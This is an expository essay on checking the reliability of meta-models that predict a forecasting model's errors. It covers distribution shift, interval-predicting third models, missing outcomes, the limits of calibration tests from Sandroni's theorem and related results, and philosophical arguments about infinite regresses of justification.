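Suppose that in January 2026 the city closes a bridge, and the primary model's five o'clock traffic forecasts are then right only half the time, whatever the kind of day. The meta-model learned from data collected while the bridge was open, so it still accepts 700 forecasts out of 1,000 and gives each a 78.6% chance of being right. A user who acts on the accepted forecasts expects 150 errors and gets 350.

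A meta-model is poorly suited to detecting distribution shift because it is usually trained on data from the same period as the primary model. A change that makes the primary model's training data irrelevant often makes the record of its errors irrelevant too. Milder changes can also cause problems. When Inácio and colleagues applied their meta-model to a new collection of series, its rankings got worse.

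*How well can we forecast future model error and uncertainty* (Solomatine, 2016) describes ways to forecast the errors and uncertainty of river-flow models. With enough past errors, one can train a second model to predict the errors that remain after the first has been tuned. One can also vary the first model's inputs and parameters to see how much its output changes. Solomatine lists the uncertainty that comes from a model with the wrong structure separately, and his methods for forecasting uncertainty cover only the other kinds. A river model that doesn't represent a new dam has the wrong structure, and its errors from before the dam are little help in predicting its errors afterward.

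Some changes do show up in the inputs. If traffic at noon is heavier than on any day in the record, a meta-model can flag the forecast as doubtful even if it has no data on the bridge. Distance from past cases is a real but moderate warning sign. When Li and Liu predicted the results of larger models than those in their records, the error tended to be greater the further a run was from the recorded ones, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.45 in three collections.

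When the inputs look normal and only their relation to the outcome has changed, the best remedy is to keep scoring the forecasts. If 78.6% of accepted forecasts should be right, about 16 of every 20 should be. After the bridge closes, only about 10 will be, which is three standard deviations too few. The traffic service would notice within about a month, but a seasonal forecaster who makes one forecast a year would need more than 20 years.

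In *Escape from model-land*, Thompson and Smith (2019) ask modellers to distinguish quantities in "model-land" from quantities in the real world. They argue that decisions are more robust when they rest on estimates of real-world quantities, with the uncertainty made plain, than when they rest on quantities that are optimal only within an imperfect model. The seasonal skill estimates of Specq and colleagues are model-land quantities, since they treat one of the model's own simulations as if it were the real outcome.

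A meta-model trained on real outcomes is partly outside model-land, because its labels come from the world. But its estimate for tomorrow applies to the real world only if tomorrow resembles the past, which past data can't guarantee. Thompson and Smith want modellers either to provide relevant information about the real target or to make clear why today's models aren't up to the task. This advice is sound but hard to follow when forecasters can't tell whether their models are up to the task, which is when they most need a meta-model.

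### A third model to check the second

*Learning Prediction Intervals for Model Performance* (Elder, Arnold and colleagues, 2020) addresses doubt about a meta-model by training a third model. The primary model sorts cases into categories, such as loans that borrowers will repay and loans that will default. The meta-model estimates the chance that each classification is right. The average of these estimates over a batch of new cases predicts the primary model's accuracy on that batch before anyone knows the outcomes. The third model estimates how far off this prediction may be, so a user might learn that the accuracy is probably within 6 points of 81%.

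The third model needs many examples of the meta-model being wrong under changed conditions. Real examples are scarce, so Elder and colleagues created them. They divided the records in a data set by one feature, such as the interest rate on a loan, then drew the training data mostly from one side and the new batch mostly from the other. By varying the proportions, they produced up to 300 scenarios per data set, from no change to complete separation. They trained the third model on 14 of 15 data sets, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each data set.

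To score the intervals, they used a cost that penalises both kinds of mistake:

$$\alpha\,\max(\delta-u,\,0)+(1-\alpha)\,\max(u-\delta,\,0)$$

Here $\delta$ is the actual error in the predicted accuracy, and $u$ is how far the interval extends on each side. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the penalty for an interval that is one point too narrow is nine times as large as for one that is a point too wide.

| Intervals around the meta-model's prediction | Average cost, records divided by a feature | Average cost, similar records removed |
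|---|---|---|
| Third model | 1.33 | 0.97 |
| Best simpler method | 1.77 | 1.15 |
| Constant width | 1.83 | 1.16 |

The last column shows results for a kind of simulated change that the third model hadn't trained on. Elder and colleagues picked a record at random and removed the 50–70% of records most like it or least like it, to imitate a group of customers arriving or leaving. The third model still did better than the alternatives, but by a smaller margin.

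Its most useful inputs came from classifiers that Elder and colleagues trained to tell the new batch from the old test data. If such a classifier does no better than guessing, the new cases look like the old ones. The better it does, the more the mix of cases has changed. This is probably the best available way to detect such a change without waiting for outcomes, and it doesn't require a third model.

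The third model was itself tested only on simulated changes. Elder and colleagues explain that labelled data sets with enough natural change are hard to obtain. Resampling changes which cases appear, but each case keeps its original outcome. In a recession, borrowers with the same income and interest rate default more often than before, and resampling old loans can't reproduce that. Comparing the inputs wouldn't reveal it either, because the inputs are the same.

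There are also fewer independent tests than scenarios. Scenarios from the same data set reuse the same records, so 15 data sets is a fairer count than several thousand scenarios. The meta-model also tends to fail in extreme cases, where a good interval matters most. On the loan data, it predicted the primary model's accuracy very well until 90–95% of the training data came from one side of the division.

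The results are fairly strong evidence that a third model can give sensible intervals when the mix of cases changes, but they provide no evidence about changes in how the outcome depends on the inputs. Like the two models below it, the third can't account for such changes, because it learned from data in which that relation stayed fixed.

### Outcomes that never arrive

The traffic at five o'clock can be measured whether or not the service issued a forecast. But if a bank turns down every applicant whose forecast is flagged, it never finds out which of them would have repaid.

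Suppose the running example were about loans, and the 300 flagged cases were never scored. The bank would know that 550 of the 700 accepted forecasts were right, but the flagged forecasts could have been all wrong or all right, so the primary model's overall accuracy could be anywhere from 55% to 85%. The bank could not tell from its records whether the meta-model was excellent, as it would be at 55%, or was withholding the best forecasts, as it would be at 85%.

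Retraining can make this worse. If the meta-model wrongly distrusts forecasts about self-employed applicants, the bank stops lending to them, and new records contain no self-employed borrowers whose repayments could correct the mistake. Accuracy on accepted cases may still look good.

The problem is milder for traders who use meta-labeling. They can use later prices to work out how a trade they skipped would have turned out, at least if the trade would have been too small to move the price.

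Outcomes can also arrive late. Elder and colleagues used only loans that had defaulted or been repaid. That is reasonable for testing a method, but it can distort a lender's estimates. A borrower who stops paying after six months has a final outcome long before one who pays on schedule for three years. Among recent loans, the finished ones may therefore include too many defaults. Waiting until all loans from a given period have ended removes the distortion, but the lender then learns about conditions from several years ago.

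The best remedy for missing outcomes is to issue a small random sample of the flagged forecasts anyway. If 30 of the 300 were issued, the gap of 28.6 points would have a standard error of about 9 points, small enough to show that the flags carry information. Under the earlier penalties of 1 for a wrong forecast and 0.3 for a withheld one, issuing a flagged forecast adds an average of 0.2 more than withholding it, so the 30 forecasts would add 6 to a total penalty of 240.

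The sample must be random. If loan officers pick the 30 flagged applicants they like best, the results will reflect the officers' judgment more than the accuracy of the flags. In medicine, acting on randomly chosen doubtful forecasts may be unacceptable, but a hospital can instead send some of the flagged patients for a more expensive test that establishes the true label.

### Choosing the best of a bad set

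A team that has avoided all these problems may still know only which of its meta-models is best. Spanos argues that ranking models doesn't show that any of them is adequate. He criticizes a common way of choosing statistical models, which scores each candidate on how well it fits the data, subtracts a penalty for complexity, and picks the one with the best score. The best known of these scores is the Akaike Information Criterion (AIC).

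Spanos illustrates the point with the population of the United States from 1955 to 1989. A straight-line relation with another variable explains 99.5% of the variation. Spanos then uses three different criteria to choose among this line and more complicated curves in the same variable, and all three lead to the same curve. But all of these models assume that the errors are independent from year to year and that the relation is stable over time, and both assumptions are false for these data. When Spanos uses a model that allows for trends and for the population in the previous two years, he finds no detectable connection between the population and the variable on which all the curves were based.

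Even when the set includes an adequate model, the criteria may pick another. Spanos shows that with 35 observations, using AIC to choose between an adequate model and one with two extra terms picks the larger model 18% of the time. A user who sees only the selected model doesn't learn this error rate.

For meta-models, the lesson is to add a test that all the candidates can fail. Beating four rivals is not such a test. Doing better than the base rate on new data is one, and so is checking that forecasts given a 78.6% chance of being right are right about that often. (Such a check has its own limits, because a forecaster who knows nothing about the events can pass some tests of calibration.)

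Critics often object that testing a model's assumptions is circular, because every test makes assumptions of its own and so seems to need another test. Some tests even assume what they are meant to check. Spanos replies that calculating a test's false-alarm rate requires no assumptions beyond those of the model under test. The tester assumes that they all hold, works out what the data should then look like, and compares that with the actual data.

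One test counts runs, which are stretches where the model's errors keep rising or keep falling. If the errors are independent and come from the same distribution, 100 of them should contain about 66 runs. Far fewer runs would suggest that the errors drift slowly up and down and that something in the model is wrong. The test doesn't require the errors to be normally distributed, so it works even if the model is also wrong to assume they are.

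The chance of catching a fault is harder to calculate, because one must specify the fault and assume that the rest of the model is sound. Spanos recommends using several tests that rely on different assumptions, so that a fault that distorts one test is likely to show up in another. He also warns that a failed test shows that something is wrong but not which alternative is right, and that a model may pass only because the test was too weak.

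This answers the charge of circularity well, because a test can discredit a model without first establishing another in its place. It helps less in showing that a meta-model can be trusted, since passing a test is evidence only against faults that the test was likely to catch.

A few outcomes provide little evidence of whether a meta-model works. Suppose we test the claim that the forecasts it accepts are right 78.6% of the time, and reject the claim if 18 or fewer out of 28 are right. We would wrongly reject a true claim about 6% of the time. But if the accepted forecasts are really right only 70% of the time, no more often than forecasts in general, the meta-model will still pass about two times in three.

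## What tests on past outcomes cannot prove about a forecaster

Some tests would prove little about a forecaster even with unlimited outcomes. Someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass any calibration test if they know the test in advance, can choose their forecasts at random and have enough days to forecast. A meta-model that knows nothing about the forecasting models it judges can pass under the same conditions.

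### Calibration without knowledge

In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid showed that a forecaster who follows the rules of probability must expect to be calibrated in the long run. He doubted that any such forecaster could be calibrated whatever the weather turned out to be. Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none can. For any fixed rule that turns the record so far into a forecast, someone who knows the rule can describe a climate in which the chance of rain always differs from the forecast. In an extreme version, it rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise, so the forecasts miss the observed frequencies by at least 50 percentage points.

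Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that a forecaster can avoid this problem by randomising. They treat forecasting as a game against Nature, an opponent who picks the weather. Nature wins if the forecaster can't randomise, as in Oakes's proof, but a forecaster who can is able to bring the stated probabilities as close as they like to the observed frequencies, whatever Nature does.

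Suppose the forecaster randomises by tossing a coin each morning to choose between a 49% and a 51% chance of rain. Even an adversary who controlled the weather and knew this method couldn't arrange for the 49% days to be wetter than the 51% days, because they wouldn't know the result of that day's toss. If it rains on half of all days, both forecasts are off by only about a point. If it rains more often, the forecaster can move to higher numbers.

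Hart (2022) recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* that many journals turned down the paper reporting this result without review because the claim "cannot be true". His own proof uses the minimax theorem, which concerns two-player games with finitely many strategies. The theorem implies that if you could always find a good reply when you knew how your opponent would randomise, then a single randomised strategy does equally well against every opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, you can at least break even on average if you know your opponent's habits, but you can also do so without knowing them, by randomly playing each move a third of the time.

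Applied to the weather, the argument starts by supposing that the forecaster knows Nature's strategy. The forecaster can then work out the chance of rain each day and announce it, rounded to one of $N$ permitted values. Over $T$ days, the expected gap between forecasts and frequencies is at most

$$\frac{1}{2N}+\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{N}{T}}$$

The first term comes from rounding and the second from luck. By the minimax theorem, a forecaster who doesn't know Nature's strategy has a randomised strategy that achieves the same bound. With $T = N^3$ the bound equals $1/N$, so ten permitted forecasts and 1,000 days are enough for an expected gap of at most 10 points. Lowering that limit to 5 points this way takes 8,000 days, about 22 years.

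A tester might try to make the calibration test harder by checking selected groups of days separately. Suppose the weather alternates between two dry days and two wet ones, and the forecaster says 50% every day. These forecasts are calibrated overall, and also within the odd-numbered and the even-numbered days. But a tester who looks only at days that follow two dry ones will find that it always rains. *Calibration*, a survey of the field by Foster and Vohra (2011), describes a result by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra that a randomising forecaster can, in the long run, simultaneously pass every such check that a computer program could carry out.

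### Sandroni's theorem

The weakness extends beyond calibration. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, considers any pass-or-fail test of a series of forecasts and outcomes, provided only that it rarely fails a forecaster who states the true probabilities.

Let $T(s,f)$ be the verdict on forecasts $f$ after a sequence $s$ of $n$ outcomes. Let $P$ be a probability distribution over such sequences, and $f^P$ the forecasts of someone who knows $P$. Suppose that for every $P$,

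$$\Pr_{s\sim P}\big[T(s,f^P)=\text{pass}\big]\ge 1-\varepsilon$$

Then there is a randomised forecasting method $F$ such that for every sequence $s$,

$$\Pr_{f\sim F}\big[T(s,f)=\text{pass}\big]\ge 1-\varepsilon$$

The randomness in the first line comes from the outcomes, and in the second it comes only from the forecaster's own random choices. So the ignorant forecaster is guaranteed the same minimum chance of passing as the expert.

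The proof again uses a game:

1. Nature picks a sequence of outcomes, possibly at random. The forecaster picks a forecasting method, also possibly at random, and wins if the test returns "pass".
2. Suppose the forecaster knew how Nature randomises. A lottery over sequences is itself a probability distribution, so the forecaster could announce its true probabilities and would win with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.
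3. A winning reply therefore exists for every strategy of Nature. By a version of the minimax theorem that allows infinitely many possible forecasts, a single randomised method wins with at least that probability against all of them.

Requiring a test to pass forecasters who give the true probabilities limits what it can reject. Suppose the test lasts four days and must pass such forecasters at least 95% of the time. If the true chance of rain is 50% every day, each of the 16 possible sequences has a probability of 6.25%. Rejecting a forecaster who says 50% on even one of these sequences would therefore fail a truthful forecaster too often, so anyone can pass by saying 50% every day. From the fifth day on, the test can reject some sequences, such as five wet days in a row, and a forecaster who doesn't know the true probabilities may have to start randomising.

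The theorem implies that if the buyer of a meta-model announces a test of this kind in advance, a seller could in principle pass it without knowing anything about the primary model.

### Ways around the theorem

Choosing the test after the forecasts are in is an easy and sensible precaution, as long as the forecasters can't guess how the tester will choose. Foster and Vohra object that a forecaster can treat a secret test as a random mixture of known ones, and that a mixture of tests that pass the truth also passes the truth. But this assumes that the forecaster knows the odds with which the tester chooses. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, note that no method can fool all such tests at once.

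Another way to keep a test from being fooled is to let it run forever. Dekel and Feinberg (2005) showed that some tests on an infinite sequence of outcomes can't be fooled, though their proof relied on a disputed assumption about infinite sets. Olszewski and Sandroni built such a test without that assumption. They fix an endless list of sequences that comes arbitrarily close to every possible sequence. For each theory a forecaster might announce, they draw a zone around every sequence on the list, leaving out the listed sequence itself. They make the zones so small that the theory assigns them almost no total probability, and they fail the theory if the outcomes land in them. Repeating this with ever smaller zones brings the chance of rejecting a true theory down to zero. If an ignorant forecaster picks theories at random, their zones all surround the same listed sequences and so overlap,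 and some outcomes would make almost all of those theories fail.

This exception to the impossibility is real but impractical. Olszewski and Sandroni claim only that an ignorant forecaster would fail on some outcomes, not that it is likely to fail. They can change the test so that every rejection comes after a finite time, but the wait may be extremely long. The test also requires the forecaster's whole theory, including what it would have forecast after histories that never happened. Shmaya proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass tests that use only the actual forecasts and outcomes, even with infinite data.

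Restricting what the forecaster may claim helps more. Suppose everyone knows that the chance of rain is either 25% every day or 75% every day, and the forecaster must say which at the start. After 100 days, the tester passes "25%" if it rained on fewer than 50 days and "75%" if it rained on more. An informed forecaster passes almost every time, while one who guesses by tossing a coin fails about half the time.

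The minimax argument does not apply here because the restricted test excludes a forecast that Sandroni's condition would require it to pass. If a coin toss decided between the two climates, the correct forecast would be 50% on the first day and would then move towards 25% or 75% as the outcomes came in. An ignorant forecaster could use this forecast too, but the restricted test rules it out by requiring forecasters to commit on the first day.

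Researchers have found more natural restrictions. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) restricts theories to those in which the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability. The survey by Foster and Vohra describes another test, in which forecasters must name a date by which they will have learned enough to make sharp predictions. Any restriction requires the tester to know something about the world already. For example, if the chance of rain is really 50%, the test with two climates rejects the correct forecast.

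*The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) constructs a fast test that nobody can fool without solving computationally difficult problems. The survey explains the idea with factoring, which means finding the numbers that multiply to give a large number. The test treats the outcomes as a number followed by its possible factors. If those factors turn out to be correct, the test fails any forecaster who didn't give them a high probability. An ignorant forecaster would have to factor the number to pass.

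This example was constructed to make a point, since real rainfall doesn't encode factorisations. It also doesn't make ordinary calibration tests reliable, because Hart notes that simple procedures can pass them. The more useful lesson, which Foster and Vohra draw, is to be suspicious when a very complicated forecaster passes a very simple test.

These approaches all treat expertise as knowing the right probabilities. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023) instead treats it as the ability to find things out, and replaces the test with a contract that experts should accept and impostors should refuse. Suppose a clinical trial has either a 75% or a 25% chance of success. An expert can run a pilot study that costs $4 and identifies the right figure 75% of the time. The contract pays $37, but whoever accepts it must predict which outcome of the trial won't occur and pay back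 $80 if it does.

An impostor who thinks success and failure are equally likely expects to repay $40 on average and lose $3. An expert with the same belief can run the pilot study first, then name the outcome that its result makes less likely. That outcome occurs 3/8 of the time, so the expert repays $30 on average and comes out $3 ahead after paying for the study.

The contract doesn't keep out overconfident impostors. Someone who is certain that the treatment has a 25% chance of success would name success and expect to pay back only $20. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can deter all impostors regardless of what the impostors believe. Still, it seems right to ask whether a forecaster can find out something useful about a new case, which is close to what users want from a meta-model.

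### Comparing two forecasters

The most practical solution is to compare forecasters with each other. Foster and Vohra's survey describes a 2008 test by Al-Najjar and Weinstein for two forecasters, one of whom knows the truth. The test can be understood as comparing the probabilities that the two forecasters gave to what happened.

Let $P(s)$ be the probability that the informed forecaster gave to the whole sequence of outcomes, and $Q(s)$ the probability that the rival gave to it. Since $P$ is the truth, the expected ratio is

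$$E\left[\frac{Q(s)}{P(s)}\right]=\sum_{s:\,P(s)>0} P(s)\,\frac{Q(s)}{P(s)}\le 1$$

A positive quantity that averages at most 1 can reach 20 at most 5% of the time. So the rival has at most a 5% chance of looking 20 times better than the informed forecaster, however the rival randomises.

The informed forecaster, however, can pull ahead quickly. Suppose the true chance of rain is 80% on some days and 20% on the others, and the rival always says 50%. The informed forecaster's lead reaches a factor of 20 after about 16 days on average. If the two make nearly the same forecasts, this takes much longer, but the choice between them then hardly matters.

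Feinberg and Stewart, also in 2008, proposed a test called cross-calibration. The tester groups the days by what both forecasters said and checks calibration within each group. In the same example, the rival who always says 50% is calibrated over all days if the informed forecaster says 80% on half of them and 20% on the other half. But the rival fails cross-calibration, because it rains 80% of the time on the days when the informed forecaster says 80%.

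Both tests work only if one of the forecasters is informed. The survey cites another result by Olszewski and Sandroni, which shows that if a test always picks out a forecaster who knows the truth, two ignorant forecasters can each produce forecasts that will pass it, without coordinating. So winning a comparison doesn't show that a meta-model is good. Spanos made the same point about rankings of statistical models.

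### How much this matters for ordinary models

Hardly anyone builds a traffic or weather model to fool a test, and the theorems don't imply that models which pass are usually ignorant. A physics simulation that is calibrated without having been adjusted for calibration has passed a fairly meaningful test. The theorems matter more when developers know the test and choose or adjust their models to do well on it. This can happen without any intent to deceive, and it is a separate problem from reusing the same outcomes too often.

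Calibration is particularly easy to add to existing forecasts. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) discusses a simple procedure that replaces each of a forecaster's forecasts with the frequency of rain so far on days with the same forecast. In the long run, the new forecasts score at least as well as the originals would with their calibration error removed. The procedure requires no understanding of the weather, and it doesn't make the forecasts any better at separating wet days from dry ones.

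Choosing meta-models by calibration alone can favour useless ones. In the running example, one meta-model gives the 700 accepted forecasts a 78.6% chance of being right and the 300 flagged ones 50%. Another gives all of them 70%, so it does not distinguish between individual forecasts. Suppose that in the next 1,000 forecasts, with the same split, 80% of the accepted ones and 47% of the flagged ones turn out right. The useful meta-model is 1.4 points too low on the accepted group and 3 points too high on the flagged group. The useless one is off by 0.1 points, because 70.1% were right overall. With this split, the useless meta-model can never have the worse calibration score, because its error is the average of the other's two errors, weighted by group size.

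Finance has a similar problem with measures of past returns. Foster and Vohra point out that fund managers can use derivatives to look good for long periods while hiding the risk of a large loss. For example, a fund could sell insurance against a crash that has a 5% chance each year. The fund has a 60% chance of going ten years without a crash, and its record will look excellent until one comes. Investors who choose funds by their ten-year records will tend to choose funds like this one, whether or not the managers meant to mislead anyone.

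An ignorant forecaster's calibrated forecasts have some value, because calibration protects users from being systematically misled. Foster and Hart show that long-run calibration carries over from the Brier score to every bounded scoring rule that is proper, meaning that stating the true probability gives the best expected score. They also show that acting on calibrated forecasts leaves no regret in the long run. For example, someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is 70% could not have done noticeably better by always treating 70% as some other number.

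Proper scoring rules are still good for comparing forecasters, as Foster and Vohra stress, but they can't validate a single forecaster on their own. A meta-model with a Brier score of 0.21 may be as good as possible if the primary model's errors are pure chance and occur 30% of the time. If the errors follow a learnable pattern, a score close to zero may be possible. We can't tell these cases apart from the score alone, because the best achievable score depends on the unknown true probabilities.

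Sandroni's theorem doesn't cover a test of whether the meta-model clearly beats the base rate, because such a test breaks his condition that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities should nearly always pass. If the primary model's errors are pure chance, even a meta-model that gives every probability correctly will fail, because it cannot beat the base rate. Users lose nothing by rejecting this meta-model, since it couldn't have helped them decide which forecasts to doubt.

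## Whether every check needs a further check

Even a meta-model that beats the base rate does so only on a record of past outcomes, which may itself need checking. This leads to a regress argument, which for forecasts goes like this:

1. We may trust a forecast only if a check supports it.
2. A check supports a forecast only if the check is itself reliable.
3. Only another check can show that a check is reliable.
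4. So we would need an endless series of checks, which nobody can complete.
5. Therefore we may not trust any forecast.

The second premise requires a check to be reliable, while the third is about showing that it is. A thermometer can give the right temperature even if nobody has ever tested it. To close this gap, the second premise must say that a check supports a forecast only if someone has shown the check to be reliable. That seems too strict for thermometers, but it is close to what a buyer needs when choosing between two meta-models, because the buyer can't pick the reliable one without some evidence of which one it is.

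### Stopping, going in a circle or going on

In *Fading Foundations*, Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017) trace the problem to Agrippa, a Greek sceptic who probably lived in the first century AD. Someone who has to give a reason for every reason can stop at some point, go round in a circle or go on forever. The ancient sceptics thought that none of these options justifies anything, and that we should suspend judgment. They still saw nothing wrong with following appearances and custom in daily life, so they would presumably have accepted the everyday use of forecasts.

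Aristotle held that some things need no further proof, a view now known as foundationalism. For a forecast, the natural place to stop checking is the outcome. If a camera shows a traffic jam at five o'clock, as forecast, most people would ask for no further check. Sceptics object that any stopping point is arbitrary, because a reason for stopping there would itself need checking. This objection has some force even for outcomes, since changing the data set used as the truth can reverse a ranking of weather models. In practice, organisations often set a stopping point by rule.

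Those who accept a circle are called coherentists. The better versions of their view hold that a whole system of beliefs is justified by how well the beliefs fit together. Bertrand Russell objected that false statements can fit together too. Bishop Stubbs died in his bed, but one could write a consistent story in which he was hanged for murder.

Hardly anyone defended an endless chain of reasons until Peter Klein did around 2000, under the name of infinitism. Klein accepts that people stop giving reasons in practice ("We get tired. We have to eat."). He requires only that a further reason always be available and that we give as many as the situation calls for.

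### Hume and Savage on doubting one's doubts

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that endless doubt would destroy any belief. He reasoned that since we are never certain of a judgment, we can only give it a probability. We may be wrong about that probability, so we have to doubt it too, and then doubt our estimate of that doubt. Each step weakens the belief, "till at last there remain nothing of the original probability". Hume didn't recommend giving up all beliefs. He thought that habit and instinct keep us from following the argument to its end, and that this shows how little our beliefs owe to pure reasoning.

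Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2018), in *Till at last there remain nothing*, argue that Hume's reasoning breaks the rules of probability. Their example is Maurice, a mathematician who adds the numbers from 1 to 1,000 by hand and gets 500,500. Suppose this answer has a 90% chance of being right if Maurice's confidence in his calculation is well founded, and a 50% chance if it isn't. Many commentators have read Hume as multiplying one probability by the next, which gives 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.73, and eventually almost nothing. But this leaves out the cases where the confidence is misplaced and the answer is right anyway, perhaps because two slips cancelled out. Including them, the second figure is

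$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.86$$

The third is 0.844, and the series settles at 5/6, or about 0.833. More doubt can even raise the probability. If the two chances are 80% and 30%, and Maurice starts out thinking his confidence is as likely to be misplaced as not, the figure climbs from 0.55 towards 0.6. In both cases, the change made by each further doubt shrinks to nothing, but the probability itself doesn't. (Repeated doubt about the size of a forecast's error is a different matter, because it can make extreme outcomes more likely.)

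The statistician Leonard Savage wrote in 1954 that once we allow probabilities of probabilities, an endless hierarchy of them seems inescapable, and that this hierarchy is "very difficult to interpret". The philosopher Nicholas Rescher later argued that such a hierarchy would leave us knowing effectively nothing about the original claim.

The first step of the hierarchy is easy to interpret, at least with coins. Suppose 60% of a machine's coins are fair and the other 40% land heads nine times out of ten. A new coin then has a 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 66% chance of landing heads on its first toss. We might also be unsure which of several machines made the coin, and so on. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2013), in *A Consistent Set of Infinite-Order Probabilities*, use a model with coin-making machines to show that even an endless hierarchy can be consistent. Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2011), in *An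 Endless Hierarchy of Probabilities*, argue that such a hierarchy can still give the original claim a definite probability. This answers Rescher better than it answers Savage, who also complained that the hierarchy makes the theory less realistic.

### How the end of the chain loses its influence

*Fading Foundations* gives the general form of the reply. Suppose a claim depends on some support, such as another claim or a check. Let $a$ be the probability of the claim if the support holds, and $b$ its probability if the support fails, with $a$ greater than $b$. Then

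$$P(\text{claim}) = b + (a-b)\,P(\text{support})$$

The support may depend in the same way on a further support. Suppose there are $n$ supports between the claim and the end of the chain, and that $a$ and $b$ are the same at every link. If the end of the chain has an unknown probability $x$, repeated substitution gives

$$P(\text{claim}) = b\,\big[1+(a-b)+\dots+(a-b)^n\big]+(a-b)^{n+1}\,x$$

Each link multiplies the influence of everything behind it by $a-b$. Since $x$ lies between 0 and 1, the probability of the claim lies in a range of width $(a-b)^{n+1}$, which narrows as the chain gets longer.

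| Reasons between the claim and the unknown end | $a=0.95$, $b=0.45$ | $a=0.99$, $b=0.04$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.675 to 0.925 | 0.078 to 0.981 |
| 3 | 0.844 to 0.906 | 0.148 to 0.963 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.345 to 0.914 |
| 50 | 0.900 | 0.742 to 0.815 |
| No limit | 0.900 | 0.800 |

With the first pair of values, three reasons narrow the answer to between 0.844 and 0.906, regardless of what supports them, but with the second pair, even fifty reasons leave it between 0.742 and 0.815. Atkinson and Peijnenburg therefore see justification as a trade-off between precision and effort. We decide how precise the answer has to be and add reasons until the range is narrow enough, without needing to know whether or how the chain ends.

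The end of the chain keeps all of its influence if every link is a strict proof, meaning that the claim is certain with its support and impossible without it, so $a-b$ is 1. It also keeps some influence if the links approach certainty fast enough. For example, if $a-b$ is 3/4 at the first link, 8/9 at the second, 15/16 at the third and so on, the end keeps more than half of its influence however long the chain is.

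In the running example, forecasts are right 78.6% of the time on the kind of day that the primary model handles well and 50% of the time on other days. Someone who doesn't know which kind of day it is can still conclude that the forecast's reliability is between 50% and 78.6%. If 90% of dry days are of the first kind, compared with 20% of wet days, the range narrows to between 55.7% and 75.7%, even for someone who doesn't know whether the day is dry or wet.

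Suppose also that the weather service predicts a dry day. Its dry forecasts are right 95% of the time when its radar is working and 80% of the time when it isn't. The reliability of the traffic forecast is then between 0.717 and 0.747, whatever the state of the radar. A further check is worth making only if it could change the decision. If withholding a forecast is 0.3 times as bad as issuing a wrong one, Chow's rule is to issue any forecast that is at least 70% reliable, so the user can issue this one without asking about the radar. If withholding is half as bad as an error, the user can issue it without asking about the weather either, since a reliability of 0.50 is enough.

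But this reply is odd, because the end of the chain loses its influence fastest when $a-b$ is small, which is when the checks carry little information. If $a$ equals $b$, we know the answer at once because the support makes no difference to it.

The value that a very long chain settles on is also less useful than it looks. *A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* discusses one of Atkinson and Peijnenburg's examples, a bacterium whose ancestors go back forever. A daughter cell has a 99% chance of carrying a mutation if its mother carries it and a 2% chance if not. The formula gives the present bacterium a 2/3 chance of carrying it. But 2/3 is just the base rate, the long-run share of mutated bacteria in such a line. As a forecast for any bacterium in the colony, it would be calibrated but uninformative. To learn more about this bacterium, someone would have to test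 a close relative, such as its mother.

### Where the conditional probabilities come from

All of these calculations assume that we know $a$ and $b$. For a meta-model, these are the shares of accepted and flagged forecasts that turn out right, and validation has to establish them. With a record of only 40 forecasts, a margin of two standard errors gives a range of about 63% to 94% around 78.6%, and about 21% to 79% around 50%. Someone who didn't know what kind of day it was could then say only that the forecast's reliability was probably between 21% and 94%. Adding links to the chain would not narrow these ranges.

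Atkinson and Peijnenburg answer that conditional probabilities come from observation and experiment. For example, biologists can count how often mutated bacteria have mutated daughters. Atkinson and Peijnenburg don't claim to refute a sceptic who doubts all observation.

They also consider what happens when the conditional probabilities are themselves in doubt. The philosopher Richard Fumerton had argued that we must justify not only the support but also the claim that it makes the conclusion probable. Each of these justifications would start a new regress, and each new regress would start others. Atkinson and Peijnenburg treat a doubtful conditional probability like any other doubtful claim. If $a$ depends on some further condition $B$, then

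$$P(C \mid A) = P(C \mid A, B)\,P(B \mid A) + P(C \mid A, \neg B)\,P(\neg B \mid A)$$

where $C$ is the claim, $A$ is its support and $\neg B$ means that $B$ is false. The same formula works for $b$, with $\neg A$ in place of $A$.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that traffic conditions have changed without anyone noticing, and that forecasts are right only half the time if they have. On one of the good days, the forecast's reliability is then 0.9 × 0.786 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.757. We can then ask what supports the 10%, and what supports that. These supports form a branching network instead of a chain. Atkinson and Peijnenburg show that the network's equations resemble those behind the Mandelbrot set, a fractal, and that they still give a definite answer for a certain range of values.

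This doesn't solve the problem, because we now need four conditional probabilities instead of two, and some of them describe conditions for which there is no record. The 50% above was a guess, but we can at least bound the error that a bad guess would cause. Accuracy under changed conditions must be between 0% and 100%, so even if we know nothing else about it, the forecast's reliability on a good day lies between 0.707 and 0.807. The width of that range equals the probability that conditions have changed. A user who can show that such changes are rare therefore doesn't need to know much about their effects, although a short record is weak evidence that they are rare.

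Critics conclude that the endless chain itself justifies nothing. *A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* points out that the 2/3 for the bacterium can be deduced from the two conditional probabilities, so anyone entitled to those two figures can justify the answer in a few steps. A chain in which each claim gets its support only from the next would still have no support to pass on. Roche, in *Foundationalism with infinite regresses of probabilistic support*, argues that a foundationalist can accept the mathematical result. *Infinite Epistemic Regress and Internalism* argues that Peijnenburg and Atkinson fail to address the traditional problem.

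Atkinson and Peijnenburg don't want to argue over the word "foundationalism", but they insist that their starting points are unusual, because each one describes only what to expect if something else is true, not whether it is true.

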